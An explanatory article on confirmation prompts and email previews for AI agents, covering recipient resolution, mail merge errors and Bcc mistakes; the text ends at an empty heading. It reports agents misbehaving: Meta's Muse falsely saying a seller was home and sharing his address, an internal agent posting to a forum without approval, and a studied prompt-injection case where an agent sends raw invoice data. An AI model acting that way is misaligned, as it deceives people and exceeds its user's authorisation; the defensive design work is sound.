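# Confirming an AI agent's actions before they happen: previews, recipients and sender identity

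## What a confirmation is, and why sending email calls for one

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a mailbox, a calendar or a customer database, so it can send messages, book meetings or change records while the user does something else. Many agents stop before some of these actions and ask a person to approve or refuse. This stop is called a confirmation. The person who answers is the reviewer, usually whoever gave the instruction.

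Chat programs had little need for confirmations. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a mistake in a conversation often stays on the screen as text, while the same mistake in live software can delete a file or leak a secret. Email falls somewhere between the two, because the agent still produces only text. A user who rereads a draft can fix a wrong sentence, but once the message is sent, that sentence is in other people's inboxes.

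### From a request to a tool call

Suppose a charity worker tells her AI agent to "tell the volunteers that Saturday starts at 10". She means the 62 people on Saturday's rota. The agent searches the charity's mailing lists, picks one called "Volunteers (all)", and writes a short, polite and accurate message. No attacker or malfunction is involved. "The volunteers" fairly describes both groups, and the agent chose the larger one.

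The model produces only text, so it cannot send anything by itself. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and gives the exact values for it, called arguments. For email, the arguments include the addresses, subject and body. One example call in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also has a field for blind copies, which is easy to forget. Software around the model, called the harness, receives the call and either passes it to the mail service or does not. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes this division of labour: "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes."

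A structured call is easy to inspect. The mail service can check that every required field has a value and that the account has permission to send. These checks don't help the charity worker, because "Volunteers (all)" is a valid list. Zhu and Cai point out that arguments can be valid and still mean the wrong thing. Only someone who knows what she intended can tell that this list is the wrong one.

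A confirmation belongs after the model writes a tool call and before the call runs. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes this for an agent that acts by writing code. The system scans the finished code for tool calls, and if one matches a rule, execution pauses until it gets explicit approval. An operator can also make the approval automatic, but then no person confirms the action. Actions that only read information usually don't need confirmation. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, agents read logs and documentation freely, but under the standard policy they wait for a yes or no before submitting a job.

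Different programs can ask the user for confirmation. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that separates the host, the application the user works in, from the server, the program that offers the tool. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) identify two points where a person can step in. The host can prompt the user before it forwards the call, or the server can send back a question for the host to display, if the host supports that. Some servers rely on neither and instead require an extra argument such as "confirm=true", which the model can fill in itself. Yao and colleagues do not count this as confirmation, and they seem right, because the decision has to come from outside the model.

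The standard's own text, Model Context Protocol (2026), recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it prescribes no particular interface and leaves the rest to developers. Yao and colleagues traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source hosts and developer kits and found no approval step in 32 of them, including 16 of the 25 finished applications. Developer kits leave approval to whoever builds on them. On the server side, they estimate that 90% of tools that can act irreversibly have no confirmation of their own. Approval steps are probably more common in commercial products. When they added seven closed-source applications, judged from documentation, the share of application-and-tool pairings with no approval fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. Still, the charity worker cannot assume that a question will appear.

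Some developers train the model itself to ask for confirmation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent trained to do this before actions that affect the world, and gives sending an email as one of two examples. In OpenAI's tests the agent asked before 91.0% of relevant actions, which the company considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test, and before 99.9% of "high-stakes communications". A note about Saturday's start time is presumably not high-stakes. A model trained this way has to recognise when to ask, whereas a harness rule can stop every call to the send tool.

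### Plans, permissions, watching and logs

Products offer several other forms of control that look like confirmation, and people tend to lump them together.

Approving a plan is different from confirming an action. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers an agent that works inside a web browser. In one version of the product, the agent first proposes a plan that lists the websites it will use and the approach it will take. After the user clicks "Approve plan", it works independently within those limits, though it still checks before certain sensitive steps. For the charity worker, the plan might be to find the volunteers' list, write a message about Saturday and send it. She would be right to approve it, because the mistake happens later, when the agent chooses the list. A confirmation comes after that choice, when the action's arguments exist.

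A standing permission also covers actions that nobody has thought of yet. The same guide distinguishes "Allow this action", which covers one action, from "Always allow actions on this site", which lasts until the user revokes it. If the charity worker has granted the second for her webmail, the agent sends Saturday's message without asking, and next month's too. It still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization. These exceptions don't explicitly include sending a message, although Anthropic elsewhere advises users to stay close to work that involves "messages sent as you".

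Watching differs from confirming because the agent does not wait for an answer. OpenAI's agent has a "Watch Mode" for sensitive settings such as a logged-in email account, and it pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. Even a user who is present may have only a second or so to notice the wrong list and stop the send. There is some evidence that people move towards this kind of supervision with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems reasonable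 for code, where a programmer can often revert a bad edit. It works badly for email, where the first visible sign of trouble may be a reply from someone who should never have received the message.

A log helps only after the agent has acted. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry rightly lists the record of the agent's activity separately from its approval requirements, stop button and watch mode. On Monday, the charity worker can use a log to see exactly who received her message, which will help her write an apology.

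### What makes an action irreversible

An action is irreversible when the user cannot fully undo its effects on other people or systems. An action with an undo button can still be irreversible if some of its effects are beyond the user's reach. Zhu and Cai observe that sending a message or cancelling a booking "changes other people's environment", and Yao and colleagues put sending messages in the same class as deleting data and moving money.

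Saving a draft is easy to undo because nobody else has seen it and the user can delete it, unless it sits in a shared mailbox where a colleague might send it. Moving a file to the trash is nearly as easy to undo, as long as the file is still there. Emptying the trash is harder to undo, and Anthropic's browser agent is not allowed to do it, whatever permissions the user has given.

Adding a calendar event with guests usually sends each of them a message, even though it feels like editing one's own diary. Deleting the event removes the entry and often sends a second message, but it doesn't undo changes guests have already made to their plans, such as clearing an afternoon.

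One email is irreversible in the same modest way. The sender can follow it with a correction but can't undo what the recipient has already read. The same is true of a bulk email, and correcting it takes another bulk email. The tool call may not show how many people will receive the message, since a single argument, the name of a list, can stand for a handful of people or thousands. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a system that decides when an agent should ask a person, includes broadcast sends among the actions that need final approval. Its criteria also call for a pause when a small request turns into a larger tool action, which fits the charity worker's case almost exactly.

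Payments are among the hardest actions to reverse, because normally the money comes back only if someone else agrees to return it. Anthropic's guide prohibits its browser agent from making purchases or financial transactions, while OpenAI's agent can complete a purchase once the user confirms. So irreversibility is a matter of degree, and it is only one consideration in choosing which actions an agent should ask about.

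Actions of this sort seem to be rare overall. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its developer interface, Anthropic judged 0.8% to be irreversible, and its example was an email to a customer. But a Claude model did the classifying, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering. Because the sample counts calls, a programming agent that edits files all day also weighs far more than an assistant that sends one newsletter. An agent that mainly handles correspondence would surely make a higher share of irreversible calls. The same data include a cluster of agents that automatically send meeting reminders to participants, a task close to the charity worker's errand. These agents scored 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy and only 1.7 for risk. That average risk is plausible, since most reminders go to the right people, but it doesn't show how serious a reminder sent to the wrong list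 can be.

### Why "undo send" does not change this

Most people who believe they can take an email back have only used a feature that delays sending. Leggett (2009) announced Gmail's "Undo Send" as an experiment in *New in Labs*, after he had emailed "the wrong Larry". He explained that the feature held a message for five seconds and could not retrieve one that had already left. Levine (2023), in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*, says the delay is now five seconds by default and 30 at most. Microsoft also offers up to 30 seconds in Outlook.com.

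During the delay nothing has reached anyone, so cancelling really does prevent the effect. But silence counts as consent. Leggett noted that Gmail would still send the message if the browser crashed in those few seconds. The button also appears in the mail program, in front of a person who has just pressed Send, and when an agent does the sending the charity worker may not have that window open. (A longer delay, set up on purpose, can be a decent safeguard.)

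In some versions of Outlook, a sender can recall a message after it has been delivered, but only if both parties have work or school accounts in the same organisation and the recipient has not opened it. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* rules out recall over the internet or across organisations. A charity's volunteers mostly use personal addresses, so the charity could not recall messages sent to those addresses.

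### What the reviewer has to decide

If the agent stops after writing the tool call but before sending the email, the charity worker has to check whether the email is what they asked for, who it affects, and whose name it goes out in.

A message can be worded correctly and still go to the wrong people. Hers gives the right day and time, so she will approve it if she judges only the wording. She can find the mistake in the recipients only if the screen lets her compare "Volunteers (all)" with the 62 people she meant. The sender's name also matters, because recipients will read a message from her own account differently from one sent from the charity's general address. She may not be entitled to use the general address.

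The people on the list cannot object to an email before it arrives. Zhu and Cai place those affected by an agent's actions outside the system, since they may have neither delegated the task nor operated the software. Only the reviewer can object on behalf of a volunteer who is not on Saturday's rota, and she has to do it before the email is sent.

A confirmation must therefore come before the action it asks about. Zhu and Cai warn that approval prompts can come after the meaningful decision has been made, and it is easy to build such a prompt for email. For instance, the box might open after the first batch has left, or ask whether the message looks right while the mail service is already delivering it. A simple way to check is to refuse. If the charity worker presses "Refuse" and the volunteers get the email anyway, the prompt was only a notification. When Yao and colleagues ran the programming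 agents Crush and Codex CLI interactively, each showed its dialog before any call had reached the server, and cancelling prevented the call.

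## What a preview has to show

A preview is what the reviewer sees of an action before approving or refusing it. The charity worker needs a preview that makes a wrong list obvious, since her message is fine. Other reviewers need to check the wording, because an agent can write to the right person and tell them something it shouldn't.

Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's consumer agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse arranged a pickup, gave the buyer Robb's home address, and replied "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer arrived late at night. Robb was out and knew nothing about it. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* includes an exchange in which Muse later told Robb that it should stop claiming he was home when it couldn't verify this.

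Robb saw no preview because he had granted "always allow" permissions when he first let Muse into his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before giving out the address or accepting an offer. (According to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, Muse stops to ask before it sends an email or spends money, but a Marketplace chat is neither.)

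A check on recipients would not have helped, since the buyer was the right person to write to. A preview of the text would have shown Robb the address, but he might still have approved it, because someone collecting a keyboard needs to know where to go. "Yep, I'm here!" would have been easier to catch, because he knew it was false. On another item, Muse apparently told a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum, an error Meta acknowledged. A reviewer would have to remember the minimum or see it on the same screen to catch that error.

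### Field by field

The reviewer needs to see the text as recipients will see it. An email often carries two versions of its body, one in plain text and one in HTML, the formatting language of web pages, and the recipient's mail program picks which to display. AgentMail provides mailboxes for agents, and the example draft in its guide *How do I build a human-in-the-loop workflow?* has a separate field for each version. If the agent corrects the start time only in the plain version, a preview of that version will look right while most volunteers still read "9 am". A reviewer can also catch private details, such as Robb's address, in the rendered text.

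The subject line needs a separate check because an agent may start from an old message and keep its subject. A correct message about this Saturday can go out with last month's date in the subject, or as a reply in a thread called "Budget shortfall". Some volunteers will see only the subject on a locked phone.

The reviewer should be able to open the exact attachment from the preview, because the file name alone doesn't identify its contents. "rota.pdf" could be last month's rota, or the version with everyone's phone number. The file may also be missing. In TechRadar's hands-on test, *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, ChatGPT sent the email but not the attachment. A line such as "Attachments: none" close to the words "rota attached" would help the reviewer notice the missing file before sending.

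A link's visible text may not match its destination. If the preview displays the destination, a reviewer can notice that "Saturday rota" leads to an unfamiliar site or to last year's page. Who has access is harder to show, because the email doesn't contain that information. A link to a shared document may let every volunteer edit it, or may not open for anyone outside the charity. To show either problem, the preview software would have to look up the document's sharing settings.

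An agent can schedule an email or send it at once, so the preview should show the date, time and time zone of sending, or show that the email will be sent on approval. A reminder about a 10 am start is useless if it arrives at noon that day, and a scheduled time can be wrong because the agent assumed another time zone.

The recipient lines, including blind copies, let the reviewer catch a wrong list or a stranger with a similar name. They also show whether the agent has put hundreds of addresses in the "To" field, where every volunteer can read them. The sender line shows whether the message would go out from the charity's general address when the worker meant to use her own.

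### Messages filled in from a list

When a mail merge is used for bulk email, software fills the gaps in a template with details from a list and sends each person a separate copy. The charity's template might begin "Dear {first_name},". The template is correct, so a reviewer who sees only that will approve it. Any mistakes are in the list, and they become visible only when the software combines the two.

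Suppose the list "Volunteers (all)" has 340 people, and nine of them have no first name on file. Those nine will receive a message that begins "Dear ,". A coordinator once typed a note into another volunteer's name field, so his message will begin "Dear Tom (often late, ask Bev first),".

The preview therefore needs rendered samples, meaning finished messages for actual people on the list. Random samples are likely to miss the errors. Three random samples out of 340 have a 92% chance of missing all nine volunteers without names, and a more than 99% chance of missing Tom. The software should instead select messages that are likely to have problems. It can count the empty fields and show a message with one of them, show the message with the longest value (which may also break the layout or run off the end of a subject line), and add an ordinary message for comparison. A missing name is easy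 to fix, for instance with "Dear volunteer", if someone notices it before the messages are sent.

Worst-case sampling can't catch some merge errors. If the template also includes each person's shift, and someone has sorted the column of names without sorting the column of shifts, every message looks normal but nearly every one is wrong. The charity worker could catch this by looking up the message for herself or someone else whose shift she knows, so the preview should let her search for a person.

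### Where the preview gets its information

The software that builds a preview can use the agent's own description of the action, the arguments of the tool call, or a separate program's record of earlier steps.

The agent's description is the easiest to read. For the volunteer email, it might be "I'll send the volunteers a short, friendly email to let them know that Saturday starts at 10." This is accurate but omits the name of the list, which is the one detail the charity worker needs. The agent honestly misunderstood "the volunteers" to mean everyone, and it repeated the phrase in its description. Such summaries share a general weakness, which is that the misunderstanding behind a wrong action also produces a reassuring account of it. An agent following instructions planted by an attacker may also give a false account.

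The arguments don't have this problem, because they contain "Volunteers (all)" and the harness can copy that value to the screen without the model rewording it. But raw arguments can be hard to read. The sample code in Mistral's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide for developers, prints the tool's name and its raw arguments, followed by "Approve? (y/n)". That is readable enough for a short request, such as a flight to Paris on Friday, but few people will read the several screens of markup in a formatted newsletter. Raw arguments may also refer to things they don't contain, such as the members of a list or the contents of a file. A good preview takes its values from the arguments, looks up what they refer to, and lays the result out as an email.

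### When every field is correct

Even a complete and readable display of the arguments describes only one step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from accounting. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent may use the send tool, and the file name looks ordinary. If the user approves, the auditor receives data that the user had told the agent not to send.

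Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A reviewer can recognise it only by relating the proposed action to earlier events or to the files the agent used to build the attachment. A local violation can be seen in the call and its arguments, such as a proposal to send something to a prohibited recipient. The charity worker's problem is closer to a local violation, because the wrong list's name is in the call.

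The auditor example makes the problem seem slightly harder to detect than it is, because a reviewer who opened report.csv would probably notice hundreds of rows where she expected a few totals. But people don't open every attachment, and some files don't show where their data came from. For example, a total that includes accounts the user had excluded looks like any other total.

The proposed remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which gets its facts from a separate recorder and never from the agent's account of its own actions. At each step the recorder stores the operation, its actual arguments, the files and other resources involved, and the effects it observed. A monitor uses these events to track which files the agent derived from which others, where it copied them, and who gained access. When the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the history of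 everything that went into it. If $L(z)$ is the set of recorded ancestors of a file $z$, and the agent writes $z'$ from the inputs $z_1$ to $z_k$, then

$$L(z') \supseteq L(z_1) \cup \dots \cup L(z_k).$$

This rule is cautious because it keeps an input in the history even if none of its content reached the new file. The rule alone can't settle the auditor case, because a proper file of totals would have the same invoices among its ancestors. The monitor must also consider what the agent did with the invoices, and here the recorder shows that the agent selected raw rows.

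Before the agent sends the file, the monitor compares the likely effect of sending it with the user's original restriction. The result is "allowed", "violation" or, if the record has gaps, "unknown". The reviewer doesn't see this result. A statement just above the buttons begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the send would transfer the file to the approved auditor. The reviewer has to decide whether that transfer is acceptable.

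The screen follows four design principles:

1. Restate the user's intent, quoting the original restriction word for word.
2. Bind the review to the exact action. The screen shows the actual tool, file and recipient, and the software checks again if the arguments change after the review.
3. Compose the consequence, so that one statement gives the combined effect of the pending action and the relevant history.
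4. Keep every claim checkable, with links to the recorded events and with gaps in the evidence shown as gaps.

Restating the user's intent is easy, and it would have helped with Robb's minimum price. Stating the action's consequence is harder, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge the risk that reviewers may trust a confident statement that is wrong.

So a lot depends on how reliably the monitor detects violations. In a test on 120 scripted violations in email and calendar, cloud-document and procurement tasks, it raised an alert for 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. The 120 cases are variants of 24 templates, so they are less diverse than 120 independent cases would be. The monitor detected 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones, but only 51 of those 80 when part of the event record was missing. An assistant that works across several companies' services could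 easily have similar gaps in its record. How much the screen improves people's decisions is also uncertain, since its advantage over a plain chronological log in the user study could be due to chance.

### What products display

Judging by their documentation, current products mostly show much less. Developer platforms often leave the display to the application's developer. Mistral returns the pending call and waits for "allow" or "deny". Amazon's Bedrock Agents service likewise returns the function name and parameter values, and the developer's application asks the user to confirm, according to AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. Two email assistants built on the same platform can therefore give their users very different previews.

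AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says it is a mistake to show reviewers only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, the data sources or the potential consequences. The argument for the ledger is similar, except that AWS includes the agent's reasoning. That reasoning may explain why the agent picked a particular list, but it is poor evidence that the list is right, for the same reason that the agent's summary is.

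Microsoft 365 Copilot by default shows the data to be sent whenever a plugin operation does more than retrieve information. Next to the data, it shows a sentence that the plugin's developer wrote in advance, such as "Do you want to allow searching for budgets?" The developer couldn't know what a particular call would contain, so the reviewer has to rely on the data.

ChatGPT shows an approval card that describes the app and the proposed action, and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* advises users to review the app, the account and the action. TechRadar's tester saw a dialog that explained the action and clicked "Details" to read the exact email, a step that a hurried user may skip. The release notes for ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin, quoted by 9to5Mac, specify that by default a message goes out only after the user approves both the message and its recipients.

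The workplace assistant Coworker shows a plain-language summary and the relevant fields on one editable card, according to Coworker's *Understanding Draft Actions for write operations*. This seems better because the user can see the recipient and subject next to the summary, though the description is the vendor's own.

AgentMail suggests that the agent save a real draft, which a person then reviews and sends. Because the draft is the message itself, it can't omit details the way a summary can. AgentMail warns that this counts as an approval step only if the agent's access key doesn't let it send messages on its own. A single draft also won't show how a mail merge handles a list of 340 names.

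A preview is no use if the product doesn't stop to show it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude repeatedly created an email draft without asking, although they had set that action to "Needs approval". The setting didn't do what its label suggested, though an unsent draft does little harm. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. By September, OpenAI listed an "Always allow" option for some personal accounts, but not for actions that need an additional safety review, which can include sending email. Where such a permission applies, the user is in the position Robb was in.

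### A preview for the volunteer email

The charity worker's preview could look like the one below. Her request comes from the recorded conversation. The sender, subject and text come from the tool call, and the three lists come from the record of the agent's search. No part of it relies on the agent's own description. The lines under "What will happen" describe the effect of sending without calling the choice of list a mistake.

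```
SEND THIS EMAIL?

You asked:     "Tell the volunteers that Saturday starts at 10"

From:          Janet Pryce <janet@charity.example>
               (your own account)
To:            Volunteers (all): 340 people, a separate copy each
               [Show all names]  [Find a person's message]
Cc and Bcc:    none
Sends:         as soon as you approve
Subject:       Saturday 14 November: 10 am start
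Attachments:   none
Links:         none

MESSAGE TO AMINA YUSUF

   Dear Amina,

   This Saturday, 14 November, we start at 10 am.
   Thank you for your help.

   Janet

GREETINGS TO CHECK

   No first name, 9 people:   "Dear ,"
   Longest name, 1 person:    "Dear Tom (often late, ask Bev first),"

HOW THE AGENT CHOSE THE LIST

   Its search for "volunteers" found three lists:
      Volunteers (all)             340 people   <- this email
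      Volunteers (Saturday rota)    62 people
      Volunteers (drivers)          18 people
   [Open the search record]

WHAT WILL HAPPEN

   340 people will receive this email.
   278 of them are not on the Saturday rota.

[Send to 340 people]     [Edit]     [Refuse]
```

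## Recipients: how many, who they are and how the list was made

The preview of the volunteer email shows 340 recipients, but the tool call contains only the name of a list. The preview software has to work out who would receive the email, and it can go wrong in several places.

### From "the volunteers" to a set of addresses

A patient person could check 340 names by hand. Suppose instead that the charity is a branch of a national organisation and the agent picks the national list, "Volunteers (UK)". The charity worker still wants to reach only the 62 people on Saturday's rota.

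The agent first matches a name such as "the volunteers" to one of the lists or contacts it can reach. If the user says "tell Sam" and the address book has three Sams, the agent has to choose one. According to Nylas, a company that connects software to mailboxes, the model can also get an address wrong by making one up or by taking one that an attacker has planted in a forwarded thread. For replies, Nylas recommends that the software copy the recipient from the original message and ignore any address the model proposes. This doesn't work for a new message to "the volunteers", because there is no original to copy from.

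The software then expands the group by replacing its name with its members, which may also be groups. "Volunteers (UK)" consists of three other lists: North with 2,150 entries, South with 1,730 and Events with 1,060. The software has to open each one and continue until only individual addresses remain. It also has to keep track of the groups it has already opened, because two groups can contain each other by mistake. In this case it finds 4,940 entries.

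Some of these are duplicates. Ninety people on the Events list are also on a regional list, and they should get one email each. The software finds them by comparing addresses, ignoring stray spaces and capitalization. Comparing names would be a mistake because different people can have the same name. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* describes how Shalini Dinesh let Meta's Muse handle the replies to her son's birthday invitations, and Muse merged two children with the same first name into one. Dinesh noticed when she checked the list. Comparing addresses can still miscount people, since a couple may share one address and a volunteer may have signed up with two.

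Finally, the software removes people who have opted out. In this case there are 38 of them:

$$4{,}940 - 90 - 38 = 4{,}812$$

The 38 must be a count of addresses after duplicates are removed. If someone who opted out was on two lists and the software subtracted both entries as well as the duplicate, the total would be one too low.

The 4,812 addresses that remain are the resolved recipients, and this is the number that belongs in the preview. If all 62 people on the rota are among them, 4,750 others will learn that "we start at 10 am" on a day when they aren't working. The preview should show the exclusions as well. A volunteer who opted out of the newsletter may still be on Saturday's rota, and if the software silently drops her, she will turn up at the old time. (The list can also change between the preview and the send, which is a question of what the approval covers.)

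### When one recipient is thousands of people

The agent may not need to expand the national list into individual addresses. If the list has its own address, such as volunteers-uk@charity.example, the agent can put that address in the "To" field and the mail server will send the email to everyone on the list. Software that counts the entries in the field will then display "1 recipient", even though 4,812 people will get the email.

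To show the real number of recipients, the harness has to look up the group's members before it asks for approval. Sometimes it can't, because the group belongs to another organisation or its owner has hidden the member list. The preview should then show "a group, size unknown", and the reviewer would be wise to assume it's large.

A preview can easily fail to show everyone who will receive a message. Nylas recommends a "dry run", in which the software shows a person the intended recipients and sends nothing. Nylas rightly says this can catch an address at a permitted company that belongs to the wrong person. But its sample code returns the "To" field exactly as the agent filled it in, so a group address would appear as one line. Copied and blind-copied recipients would not appear at all, although the same code checks all three fields for forbidden domains. The sample's hourly limit also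 counts a message to thousands of people as one send.

Chat channels and forums raise the same problem, even without addresses. At Meta, an engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. According to Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, the answer was meant only for the engineer, but the agent posted it on the forum without approval. An employee acted on the advice, which was wrong. The Information reports that the episode exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who weren't authorised to see it, though a Meta spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled". A confirmation prompt that named only the thread might not have helped the engineer much, but "Everyone with access to this forum will see this reply" would have made the mistake plain. The advice would still have been wrong,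 and the engineer might have followed it anyway.

### What a count can and cannot catch

A charity worker who expects about 60 recipients ought to stop when she sees a count of 4,812, even if she hasn't read any names and doesn't know how the lists work. This is the main argument for showing a count, which takes up one line and exposes the mistakes that reach the most people.

It works only because she knows roughly how many people she means to contact, and a new colleague might not know that. Even she might not notice the wrong list if it had 70 people on it.

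A count also has a blind spot that no amount of knowledge removes. Let $I$ be the set of people she intends to reach and $R$ the resolved recipients. Then

$$|R| - |I| = |R \setminus I| - |I \setminus R|$$

The first term on the right is the number of people who will get the email by mistake, and the second is the number who should get it but won't. A count shows only the difference between them. For the national list, that is 4,750 minus zero, which is hard to miss. But suppose the agent picks last Saturday's rota, which also has 62 people, 40 of whom are working again this week. Then 22 people will get the email by mistake and 22 will be left out. The difference is zero, so the count looks right. The 22 who were left out are the bigger problem, because they will arrive at the wrong time.

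A recipient count won't reveal one wrong person among 62 if that person has replaced someone else. If the wrong person is an addition, the count is 63, but few people know the size of a rota precisely enough to notice. For some messages, one wrong recipient is the worst outcome. Mistakenly sending a start time to 4,812 volunteers is embarrassing, but sending one stranger a rota with everyone's phone number could do real harm.

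### What to put beside the number

The preview can show the reviewer more than the number of recipients. The table compares five displays on three mistakes: using the national list, using last Saturday's rota, and including a stranger in place of one volunteer.

| Display | National list (4,812 people) | Last Saturday's rota (also 62 people) | One stranger among 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare count | Visible if she knows roughly how many she meant | Hidden | Hidden |
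| Count beside the expected number | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |
| Split by inside and outside the organisation | Visible only through the totals | Hidden | Visible if everyone else is inside |
| List of new or unusual addresses | Visible, since most names are new to her | Mostly hidden | Visible if the charity has never written to the stranger |
| Searchable full list | Visible | Visible if she looks up someone who should be there and isn't | Visible if she reads every name |

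The expected number helps a reviewer who doesn't remember the size of the group, but it has to come from a source other than the agent, because the agent would answer 4,812. Past messages are a better source: "Your last five emails to volunteers went to between 55 and 65 people." The reviewer can also supply the number herself, for example by typing it before she approves.

If the rota exists as a list, the software can compare names rather than just totals, and show both groups that the totals don't reveal: "22 of these people are not on this Saturday's rota. 22 people on the rota will not receive this." The preview of the volunteer email already includes the first line, and the second is at least as useful. The software can't produce either line when the user has a group in mind but no list of its members, as with "everyone who helped at the fair".

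Counting recipients inside and outside the organisation separately suits a company whose staff rarely write to outsiders in bulk. If the preview of an internal memo shows "214 colleagues, 1 person outside", the reviewer knows to check the one outsider. The separate counts help the charity little, because its volunteers use personal addresses and nearly all of them count as outside.

Flagging new or unusual addresses is the most promising way to find a single wrong recipient, since the software does the searching. Vitor Carvalho and William Cohen tested this idea in *Preventing Information Leaks in Email* (2007). They treated the wrong recipient as an outlier, the person who fits least well with the text and the other recipients. They added simulated wrong recipients to real emails from the energy company Enron and trained a system to pick them out, which it did in almost 82% of test cases.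 That is encouraging, but planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, and the figure doesn't measure how often the system would raise false alarms. The method also suits personal correspondence better than bulk email, because a newsletter to several thousand people may have hundreds of unusual addresses, too many for a short list.

The full list contains the evidence for every mistake in the table, but nobody will read 4,812 names. With a search box, the charity worker can look for someone who should be there and someone who shouldn't. Those two searches would probably show that the list came from last Saturday's rota, if she picks people whose shifts she remembers. Full lists are easier to check when nobody is waiting for an answer. Nylas suggests at least 14 days of dry runs before an agent goes live, with a person auditing the recipients by hand. It considers the agent unready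 if it would have written to the wrong person even once.

I would show the count and the comparison by default, followed by a few unusual addresses and a link to the rest.

### Warnings that mail software already gives

Mail programs have had to deal with these mistakes for years, and agents could reuse some of their solutions. In organisations that run Microsoft's mail server, Outlook displays short notices called MailTips above a message while the user is writing it. One appears when the message would reach more than a set number of recipients, 25 by default. It counts the members of groups, so a single group address can trigger it. If an administrator has switched it on, another warns about recipients outside the organisation, including external members of a group.

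Gmail marks external recipients in workplace accounts and can warn users before they reply to someone outside the organisation who isn't in their contacts. In 2009 Google introduced an experiment called "Got the wrong Bob?", which checked recipients against the groups of people a user usually wrote to together. If one recipient seemed out of place, it suggested a more likely person with a similar name. Carvalho and Cohen had tried a similar approach.

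Bulk-mail services such as Mailchimp usually remove duplicates and unsubscribed addresses themselves, then show the name of the audience and the number of recipients on a last screen before sending. The screen gives no expected number to compare the count with, so this check has the strengths and weaknesses already described.

Like the "undo send" button, these warnings appear only in the mail program, so when an agent sends the email, the harness must fetch the information and put it in the preview. This is fairly simple for Microsoft accounts, because Microsoft lets other software request MailTips for a list of addresses. The response can include how many members a group has and how many of them are outside the organisation. Developers can therefore choose whether to show these numbers or just "1 recipient" for such a group.

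### When recipients can see each other

An email sent to the right people can still harm them by showing each of them who the others are. Every recipient can see the "To" and "Cc" addresses, but not the "Bcc" addresses.

In September 2021, weeks after the Taliban took control of Afghanistan, a team at the UK's Ministry of Defence emailed Afghans who were eligible for evacuation. The team helped relocate people who had worked for or with the British government. It had intended to use "Bcc" but put the addresses in the "To" field, according to the BBC's *MoD fined after email blunder risked Afghan interpreters' lives*. This disclosed personal information about 245 people to everyone on the list, according to the UK's data-protection regulator (ICO, 2023). Fifty-five of them had a small photograph on their email profiles. Two people then replied to all, and one of them gave their location. The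 regulator judged that the information could have led to deaths if the Taliban had obtained it.

The ministry asked the recipients to delete the email, change their addresses and send the new ones through a secure form. Its internal investigation found two similar emails from earlier that month, to 13 and 55 addresses. Together the three emails exposed 265 different addresses. The lists had 313 entries in total because some people were on more than one. The regulator set a starting fine of £1,000,000 and later reduced it to £350,000.

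None of the five displays in the table would have caught this error. The 245 addresses were in "To" instead of "Bcc", and a careful reader of the names would have found nothing wrong, since there is no suggestion that anyone on the list was a stranger. An agent can easily make the same mistake, because the "To" and "Bcc" arguments both accept the same kind of value. The preview should therefore describe the effect: "Each of these 245 people will see the other 244 addresses." A reviewer is more likely to react to that than to the word "To".

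When an agent sends an email to a mailing list's address, recipients normally see only that address, but if the agent expands the list first and puts the individual addresses in "To", they see every address. A preview that expands a mailing list to show the reviewer who is on it therefore has to make clear which way the agent will send the email.

The ICO does not consider careful use of "Bcc" sufficient. It found that relying on it "carries a significant risk of human error", and its guidance calls for bulk email services, mail merge or secure data transfer when the information is sensitive. Sending each person a separate copy reveals no one else's address. An agent should do this by default for bulk email, and should need a specific reason to list people in a visible field.

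The ministry also introduced a "second pair of eyes" rule for the team, under which one member of staff checks another's email before it goes to multiple external recipients. This is effectively a confirmation step. The regulator welcomed the changes but gave no figures on how many mistakes such a check catches. A colleague who reads only the text of the email would miss this mistake.

### A channel with almost the right name

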